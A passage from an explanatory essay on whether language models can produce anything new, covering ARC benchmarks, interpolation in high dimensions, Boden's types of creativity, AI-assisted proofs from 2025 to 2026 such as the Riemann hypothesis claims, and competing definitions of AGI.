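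In a later talk summarised by The Decoder, Chollet said that deep learning is good at recognising things that look alike but often misses the structure shared by things that look different. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), by September 2026 he was saying that progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence.

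Someone could keep Chollet's earlier claim by refusing to call o3 a language model. But the claim would then apply only to models that answer without extended reasoning, and would have little bearing on the systems most AI discussions are now about.

### What counts as interpolation

Critics often put the idea of blending more technically, by saying that neural networks only interpolate. For numbers, interpolation has an exact meaning, which is handling a new case that lies within the range of the training examples. If those examples are 1, 2 and 5, then handling 3 is interpolation and handling 7 is extrapolation. In two dimensions, the range is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the training points. Mathematicians call this area the convex hull.

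Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this definition and reached a surprising result. With more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. Each extra dimension gives a point another way to be outside, so the number of training points needed to surround it grows exponentially. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points, $N$, is greater than about:

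$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

With 100 dimensions, this comes to about 11 trillion points. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 dimensions.

The researchers expected the objection that interpolation happens in the representations a network learns, not among raw pixels, so they tested a trained image network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of new pictures from a large photograph collection fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate almost all the time.

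Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network may use many numbers to represent a space that has only a few dimensions. Suppose the training points are at 0° and 90° on a circle of radius 1, and the new point is at 45°. The new point lies between the other two when measured by angle, so it counts as interpolation. In horizontal and vertical coordinates, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new point, at about (0.71, 0.71), is off the straight line that joins them, so it counts as extrapolation.

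To find the smaller space, Bonnasse-Gahot took image classifiers that represent each picture as 128 numbers just before labeling it. He trained a second network to compress those 128 numbers into a few and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the classifier to work as well as before. In this smaller space, the vast majority of new pictures fell inside the hull.

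Squeezing can also make extrapolation look like interpolation, as Balestriero and colleagues had warned. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but flattening the cube onto paper can put some corners inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's method is less open to this objection because it keeps the information the classifier needs. He also found that whether a new picture lies inside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, and that its closeness to the training pictures is a better one. The two papers partly agree, since Balestriero and colleagues also reject the hull as a way to predict whether a network will get a new case right.

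Both papers are about image classifiers. It is unclear which numbers inside a language model should be used to draw a hull, and the answer would not settle whether the model can produce anything new, because interpolation can produce something new. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the elements around a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 72. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886, and its atomic weight is 72.6. Mendeleev's harder achievement was making the table, which let him see which elements to interpolate between.

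### The argument in steps

The best general case for the no-novelty claim builds on Chollet's earlier account:

1. Everything a language model produces depends on its design, its training and its prompt.
2. From these, the model can only fetch stored patterns and blend similar ones.
3. Fetching and blending never produce anything new.
4. Therefore a language model cannot produce anything new.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is true, but a similar statement is true of people, whose ideas depend on their genes, upbringing and surroundings. Critics sometimes strengthen the premise to say that everything comes from the training text, which is false of current systems. Reinforcement learning adds information about which of a model's own solutions were correct. A model that presses a button in a game without instructions can also learn from the result, which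 its training text may not have contained.

The second premise was most plausible when GPT-4o was scoring 5% on ARC. It is hard to defend as a claim about all transformers, because Garg and colleagues' small network learned linear functions that it had not stored. The evidence for large models is less direct, since nobody can list what their weights contain. But a model that finishes most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, has at least combined known operations to suit each game.

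Long multiplication is a problem for the third premise. A pupil who has memorised the times table and the method of carrying can multiply any two 20-digit numbers. There are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ ordered pairs, so almost certainly nobody has ever calculated the product of a pair picked at random. The pupil takes each step from memory, and the result is new. A language model that reasons in steps can get new results in the same way, because each step becomes part of the input to the next.

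A defender of the argument may answer that an unfamiliar product is only trivially new, and that "new" was meant in a deeper sense. That is reasonable, but the defender must then define that sense in the third premise and show that no sequence of familiar steps can produce anything new in that sense. Doing so requires a theory of what separates a discovery from a long calculation, and none of the four claims provides one.

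A weaker claim holds up well, namely that models become less reliable the more a task differs from their training data. Examples are the disguised block problems and the unfamiliar game that GPT-5.5 misidentified as Breakout.

### New to whom, and in what way

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° has an idea of the first kind. Boden considered this kind more basic for understanding how creativity works, because a person's thinking is the same whether or not someone else had the idea first. She also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable, which rules out most randomly typed text.

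Boden distinguished three ways to arrive at such ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an established set of rules, as a chess player does with a new opening.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The mathematicians who dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines opened up new geometries in this way.

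Language models produce combinations, such as Chollet's example of a poem rewritten in Shakespeare's style. People who say that models can't produce anything new often mean that they can't transform a field. But any transformation can be redescribed as exploration of a larger space. Dropping one of Euclid's assumptions transforms Euclidean geometry, but it is also one move among many in the space of possible sets of assumptions. A critic who uses transformation as a test would have to say in advance which rules define the space.

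In 2019, Chollet distinguished between situations that are new to a system but that its developers anticipated, and situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. He reserves the term developer-aware generalization for handling the second kind. The program that took IQ tests failed this standard because its programmers had studied the common kinds of question. Together with Boden's distinction, this gives three levels of novelty.

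| The result is new to | Example |
|---|---|
| The system | A program recovers a known equation from measurements |
| The system and its developers | A model works out the rule of a hidden ARC puzzle |
| Everyone | A model proves a theorem that nobody has proved |

Case and Danger provide an example of the first level. They adapted their ARC program to search for equations, and it rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy data. They designed the search knowing what sort of equation they were looking for.

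With language models, it is harder to say who the developers are. A problem may be unfamiliar to the engineers but well known to someone whose writing is in the training text. Suppose researchers trained a model only on text from before 1905 and it worked out special relativity. The theory would be new to the model and to everyone who wrote its training text. But the researchers already know the theory and might accidentally help the model, for instance when choosing which physics problems to train it on.

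### How far beyond the data, and at what cost

If a system acquires skill from priors and experience, we have to measure novelty against those same two things. If one model read a proof during training and another had to work most of it out, both could print the same proof, but only the second would have produced something new to it. Generalization difficulty expresses this novelty as a fraction between 0 and 1, so an output can be partly new.

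Chollet also distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalization. Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a wide range of related situations that the designers could not list, which a household robot would need to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that resemble earlier ones only in an abstract way. The claim that language models cannot produce anything new is false for local generalization, and the dispute is over broad and extreme generalization.

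A model with unlimited attempts would eventually write anything, so the claim that it can "never" produce something new is interesting only as a claim about what it can do within a budget. ARC Prize later estimated that, on 100 hidden puzzles, o3's smaller run cost $2,680 and its larger run cost $456,000. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles, at roughly $38,000 for each additional one. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

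A testable version of the claim would predict that a specific model, given a specific budget, will fail on tasks at a specific distance from its training data. The distance is the hardest part to specify, but researchers can rank tasks roughly. For example, a block-stacking task is further from the training text when the ordinary names in it are disguised.

### Learning a rule and inventing one

Learning a rule efficiently differs from inventing one. Someone wrote the rule behind every ARC puzzle and chose demonstrations that would reveal it, so the solver can assume that a rule exists and is simple enough for a person to find. An inventor cannot assume this, and often has to decide which problem to work on and what would count as solving it. In Chollet's formula, the evaluator makes these decisions by choosing the tasks, the threshold of sufficient skill and the value of each task, so a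 system gets no credit for thinking of a task worth doing.

ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further, because the player has to work out the goal of each game, though a designer still chose that goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, on average, and beat the human standard on 96% of levels. The article also includes ARC Prize's caveat that closed games with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The results are good evidence that Astra learns other people's rules quickly, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could design a game worth playing.

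Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a similar distinction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that Astra wrote out a symbolic model of each game as it played, but doubted how robust this ability would prove. He expected the model to do best where a program can check its answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Case and Danger describe a future ARC-AGI-4 as a test of "open-ended innovation", which would measure this gap more directly.

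Learning and inventing have something in common. The solver of a puzzle sees three demonstrations but isn't told the rule, so it has to think of possible rules and reject the ones that don't fit. In Boden's terms, the rule it settles on may be new to the solver. A scientist does something similar when forming a hypothesis, but may be looking for an answer that nobody knows, while someone already knows the answer to the puzzle.

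Proving someone else's conjecture falls between the two. The person who posed it has already chosen the problem and made clear what would settle it. But no one designed the problem to have a proof the solver could find, and one may not exist.

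## Have language models produced anything new?

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence on whether language models have produced anything new, because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians usually know whether anyone had already solved the problem. The early results were modest. In 2024, a model from Meta found Lyapunov functions, which prove that a moving system such as a swinging pendulum will stay stable, for 10.1% of a set of randomly generated problems. Earlier algorithms had found them for 2.1%, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, and the model needed a good deal of human help. Two years later, models were contributing to proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

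### Answers that a program can score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to search for better programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The language models propose changes, the scorer runs each new version, and the system puts the best versions into the prompts for the next round. The models' weights stay fixed, so the search improves only because its collection of good programs improves.

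AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by expanding its formulas and confirming that they give the right 16 entries.

The researchers also gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. People chose these problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers. The method only works where someone can specify in advance how to score an answer.

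### Short proofs that people had missed

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had posed independently in the 1970s. In a network of points joined by lines, a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its starting point. The conjecture is that if no single line is the only link between two parts of a network, some set of cycles covers every line exactly twice. A cube is an easy case, because the borders of its six faces are cycles and every edge belongs to two faces. Networks without ready-made faces are harder.

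The model ran 64 subagents in parallel and finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Howlett (2026) adds in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that its users had told it not to give up. The mathematician Noga Alon was surprised that such a well-known conjecture had a short proof.

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester gave the most detailed public assessment of the proof. He called it "a very nice proof" and said somebody could have found it in the 1980s. It needs no new theory, and its main ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper did not cite. Bloom suspects that people tried the natural version of the key step, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations. He also doubts that the model came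 up with the strategy on its own, because such models usually begin by looking for related papers. In July, other mathematicians had not yet fully checked the proof.

If the proof is correct, the theorem is new to everyone, though most of the ideas behind it are over 40 years old. Bloom thinks the same is broadly true of the unit distance conjecture, a problem posed by Paul Erdős that OpenAI said a model had resolved in May 2026. He expects models to settle more conjectures of this kind, but thinks such conjectures are probably a small proportion of open problems.

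A smaller case shows more clearly who contributed what. In 1965 D. H. Lehmer asked whether you can go through every arrangement of a row of objects, some of them identical, by repeatedly swapping neighbours. He conjectured that you can visit each arrangement once and return to the start, apart from a few short detours. Six dancers dressed in three colours, two in each, have 90 arrangements. The route takes 96 steps because six of the arrangements are detours, each requiring a step out and a step back.

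Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, solved the two-colour case in 2017. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) describes how he then worked with AI models on a general proof, which came to about 150 pages. In September 2026, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to solve the problem from scratch, without showing it that proof. Within a few hours, the model produced two new core ideas, dividing the arrangements into structured blocks and then connecting the blocks. The new proof has fewer than 30 pages. Lean, a program that checks proofs written as computer code, accepted it.

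Verhoeff had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful, so the improvement probably came from the newer model. Opus 5.5 may have seen his published work on two colours during training, but its proof is different and much shorter, which is hard to explain as retrieval.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve some high-profile ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released what looked much like this: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the largest claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been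 open since the 1940s.

Mathematicians had posed the open problems, and OpenAI chose which to try and which answers were worth publishing. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published roughly one group of results for every 11. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

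Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a smaller test on a fixed list of 68 open problems, its FrontierMath Erdős set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. We can't compare this result directly with OpenAI's, because the models, problems and budgets differed. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, so its figures don't give a failure rate.

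Many of OpenAI's proofs have versions in Lean, and the company warns that the others may contain errors. Reports disagree about whether a group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says it did, while International Business Times Australia says the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's warning.

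It is also unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI said nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. A prompt that only states a problem gives much less help than one that suggests a method. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

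### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a smooth flow under these equations always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models had solved the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the computing reportedly cost millions of dollars.

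OpenAI announced the result to reporters before outsiders could read the proof. It was in dispute with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on a rival proof. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's announcement with the two mathematicians' approach of publishing proofs that a computer could check.

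On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

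Understanding AI treats OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof as a solution, but Hindustan Times did not count it, listing the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that week in November. Neither Navier–Stokes proof is therefore as well established as the Riemann proof that Alpöge released on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number $s$ with a real part greater than 1 is:

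$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}$$

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find. Riemann thought that all the others very probably have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line.

The positions of the zeros limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula based on Gauss's work predicts about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, then for any $x$ of at least 2,657 the formula's error is less than:

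$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

At one million, this limit is about 550. Three AI results in 2026 dealt with the zeros.

| Date | What the result says about the zeros | Source of the result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | At least 67.2% are on the line; the earlier record was 41.6% | Research version of Claude | Lean and two Anthropic mathematicians |
| October | None has a real part above 7/8 | OpenAI's unreleased model | Unconfirmed when released |
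| November | All are on the line | Alpöge and Claude | Several independent proof checkers |

The October result, sometimes called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is much weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. It allows an error on the scale of $10^{21}$ in estimating the number of primes up to $10^{24}$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. The full hypothesis lowers that to about $10^{12}$. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he never expected to see quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime, and calls the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

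Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using software to check an AI's proof isn't circular, because a language model works statistically while a kernel applies its rules literally. Programmers have also written several kernels in different languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

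The best source on whether the proof is correct is *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, say they have "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already checked that the library states the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two comparison tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have their own correctness proofs, based on set theory, which show that they cannot accept a false proof.

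Hindustan Times had reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the code proves the right statement, but the communities' comparison settles that question. Sutherland also published a verification record, summarised in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The record covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectured versions.

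The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing is not evidence of an error.

The credit for the proof is less certain than its correctness. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders would need the full record of the work to check his account.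 According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says his work with AI came to more than 250,000 pages.

Claude is unlikely to have copied an existing human proof. The nearest candidate, a 900-page draft by the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo, takes a completely different approach. Masullo worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and had shown it to a few colleagues. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to find possible faults in the draft.

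Nobody yet knows how new the method is. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they are right, the proof contains such an idea. But the hypothesis may have been easier than people thought, as the cycle double cover conjecture seems to have been. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has cut the code to about 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to judge how new the method is.

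Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37". DeepMind's program AlphaGo played that move in 2016, and it surprised expert Go players but turned out to be excellent. In both cases, people had to work out afterwards why the result was good. But Alpöge guided Claude, whereas nobody guided AlphaGo during the game.

### An enzyme, research ideas and rejected papers

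Outside mathematics, it is often harder to tell who discovered something. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times.

The dispute is over how much of the discovery was already in the prompt. Anthropic's description of the enzyme system could be accurate either way. If the group had already identified the system and what it does, Claude added little. But if the group supplied separate observations that nobody had connected, connecting them could be a large part of the discovery. A dated record of what the group gave Claude and what Claude wrote back would help settle the question.

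Studies of research ideas can control what the model is given. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas or to review them without knowing which came from a model. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 and the researchers' ideas 4.84.

The same three researchers then tested the ideas in practice in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In this study, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers judged the resulting papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers had evidently overrated the model's ideas when judging only written proposals. The model was from 2024, so the size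 of the gap may be different now.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and let them carry out the whole project for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge another answer harshly. The test was still demanding, because the original answers were unpublished and the model could not have seen them.

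These agents could write working code, which a computer can test, but they did not produce research that experts accepted. This fits the claim that models do best where they can quickly find out whether they are right, which is narrower than the claim that they can't produce anything new.

### Good ideas that are all alike

A model can produce good ideas but few distinct ones. Si and colleagues had their model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. After a while, the model produced mostly repeats.

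Kombine, a benchmark of what Boden called combinational creativity, compared 35 models with 75 people. The models scored higher, but they converged on the same ideas. This is possible because a score for each answer doesn't measure variety across answers. Suppose 100 people each propose an invention and 80 of the proposals are different, while 100 runs of a model give only 10 different ones. The model's average proposal could still be better, even though the people came up with eight times as many different inventions.

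Variety matters in research because most ideas fail and nobody knows in advance which will work. If all the models favour the same wrong approach to a problem, running more of them won't help much. A person whose ideas are more unusual, but worse on average, may be the one who solves it.

People also converge on the same ideas, as Newton and Leibniz did when they independently invented calculus, and an idea is no less original because someone else reached it independently. Convergence limits how many new ideas a group produces, but it doesn't show that none of them are new.

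### Would the objections also exclude people?

Sceptics say that these systems only search until a checker accepts something. That is accurate for AlphaEvolve and probably for much of the work that ends in a Lean proof, but a checker helps less than the sceptics suggest. If a proof has 1,000 steps and there are 10 valid ways to continue at each one, there are $10^{1000}$ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. Lean can check whether a step is valid, but most valid steps lead nowhere, so the model needs some ability to pick promising ones.

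Human mathematicians also try ideas and check them. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a gap, and Wiles repaired it the following year with Richard Taylor's help. His proof was still original, so trial and correction do not rule out originality.

The objection is stronger when applied to efficiency. OpenAI's 10,000 agents used far more attempts than a person could make in a lifetime, so their success is weak evidence that they learn efficiently. Verhoeff's few hours with Opus 5.5 are better evidence.

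A proof can be new even if it uses only known techniques, as most published mathematics does. Bloom's comments on the cycle double cover proof suggest another objection, that the model only recombined such techniques. But he thinks a person could have found the proof decades ago, and if someone had, nobody would have denied that it was new. His complaint about missing citations is fair, but it concerns how much credit the model deserves and doesn't show that the theorem was already known.

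A more careful sceptic could say that models recombine existing tools but never invent theories. Most human mathematicians, though not the greatest, would also fail that standard. The cycle double cover proof does only recombine existing tools. The Riemann proof may introduce a new theory, depending on what mathematicians find as they work through the code.

Choosing a problem and solving it are separate achievements, and a person can get credit for either one. Grigori Perelman proved a conjecture that Henri Poincaré had posed about a century earlier, and doctoral students often work on questions their supervisors suggest. Some critics still give the credit for a language model's solution to the people who chose the problem.

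Choosing the approach is a better reason for giving people credit, because it can be a large part of solving the problem. This reason applies strongly to Alpöge, who steered Claude towards mathematics he knew, and less to Verhoeff, who chose the problem but left the new proof to the model.

The August result on the zeta function is harder to classify. Its paper lists Claude as the author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Anthropic says it produced the new bound as a by-product, and that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the result brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer, but called it AI's first major advance on the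 distribution of prime numbers.

If Anthropic's account is right, the model identified something nobody had asked for as worth keeping, which is a small part of choosing a problem. But mathematicians had long tried to raise this bound, so the model did not have to work out for itself that the bound was interesting.

### The invention gap and ARC-AGI-4

People have also chosen the problems in every ARC benchmark so far. ARC-AGI-4, the planned next version, reportedly targets an "invention gap". Case and Danger, who sketch a way to extend their ARC program to ARC-AGI-4, describe the benchmark as a test of open-ended innovation. On that description, the gap is between working out a rule that someone else made and making something worthwhile that nobody specified.

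Creating a new test of whether models can produce anything new would mean conceding that the earlier versions of Chollet's benchmarks did not measure this, because their designers already knew the right output for every puzzle and how to win every game. The earlier scores are still evidence of efficient learning, which Chollet built the benchmarks to measure.

An invention is much harder to score than a puzzle because it has no answer key. The designers could write a program that scores inventions, as AlphaEvolve's users do, but they would then have to specify what counts as success, which is part of what an inventor has to work out. They could instead ask people to rate the results. The experiments by Si and colleagues suggest that these judges should see finished work, since a proposal can look better than it turns out to be. The designers would also need to compare the answers, so that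 a thousand runs producing the same design count as one invention.

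## Which measure should be used for which judgement?

Skill matters to someone who wants a particular task done today, while skill-acquisition efficiency matters to someone who expects the tasks to change. The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders, which is one reason people looking at the same AI systems disagree about whether general AI has arrived.

### Four cases

Suppose a company needs questions answered about its customer database, which has cryptic column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The candidates are a chess engine, a language model given no examples, the same model given the company's documents and a lasting memory, and a new employee who has never used a database.

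| | Skill at chess | Skill with the database on the first day | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Better than any person | None | None |
| Language model, no examples | Far below the engine | Moderate | None, because each question starts afresh |
| Same model with documents and memory | Far below the engine | Higher, if the documents explain the columns | Improves if it makes good use of its notes |
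| Human novice | Low | Low | Improves over days and lasts for months |

The chess engine has the highest skill in the table but cannot acquire another skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts the engine Stockfish in its top class for performance but in the "narrow" column for generality.

Testing the language model without examples measures only the skill it starts with. A poor score isn't evidence that it learns badly, because it had nothing to learn from. The third candidate has the same weights, so any improvement comes from its documents and notes. It has learned something if it worked out the mixture of cents and dollars from its own failed queries, but it has mostly looked up the answer if a document lists what every column means.

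The novice may score lowest on the first day yet gain the most skill from the least information. The evidence on whether people still learn faster than models is mixed. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) compared models with eight people on language games that require strategy, and the people improved faster and more steadily. Eight people is a small sample, and the models are now old. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median tested person.

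### Rival definitions of general AI

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by skill, since how the systems came to outperform humans doesn't matter. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, repeated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but not the definition. An essay in Notes from the Circus objects that economic value depends on demand. For example, a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her fees.

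Morris and colleagues also judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. They grade performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. But they include part of Chollet's idea by requiring a general system to be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the division into "narrow" and "general" as too crude and proposed five levels of generality instead.

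ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could satisfy OpenAI's definition and fail this one if developers had trained it separately, at great expense, for every common job. A system that learned as efficiently as a bright school-leaver could also satisfy ARC Prize's definition and fail OpenAI's, because it might not yet outperform anyone at paid work.

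Another approach replaces the single threshold with a profile of abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and give 10 points each to ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a similar profile of ten abilities and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

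*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how much depends on the choice of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it applies each kind of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Kind of definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | True, if people accept the choice of tasks |
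| Economic | Work that systems could take over | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | False; the systems were only "Emerging" |
| Profile of abilities | The full range of human abilities | False; long-term memory was missing |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | False; the best contest entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Sceptical | Nothing, since it rejects any threshold | None |

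Aguilera Briones alone chose, scored and applied the definitions, and acknowledges that others might reach different verdicts. Some of the evidence is out of date, since the best contest entries now score far higher on ARC-AGI-2. These higher scores do not necessarily reverse the verdict on skill acquisition, because ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and a set of puzzles samples only a few.

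The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3. Semafor reported in April 2026 that Chollet, when the top models were scoring below 1%, said a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly within months, which was progress by his standard, but he had not said that a high score would amount to AGI. Semafor also reported that the physicist who invented the term "AGI" and the head of Nvidia had already declared that AGI was here.

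### Is there one quantity to measure?

All these definitions allow people to speak of more or less intelligence, but the essay in Notes from the Circus argues that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. It relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a quantity must have amounts that add up to larger amounts, as lengths do. An IQ score only locates a person relative to others. The Mohs scale similarly ranks minerals by hardness, and its steps are unequal. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

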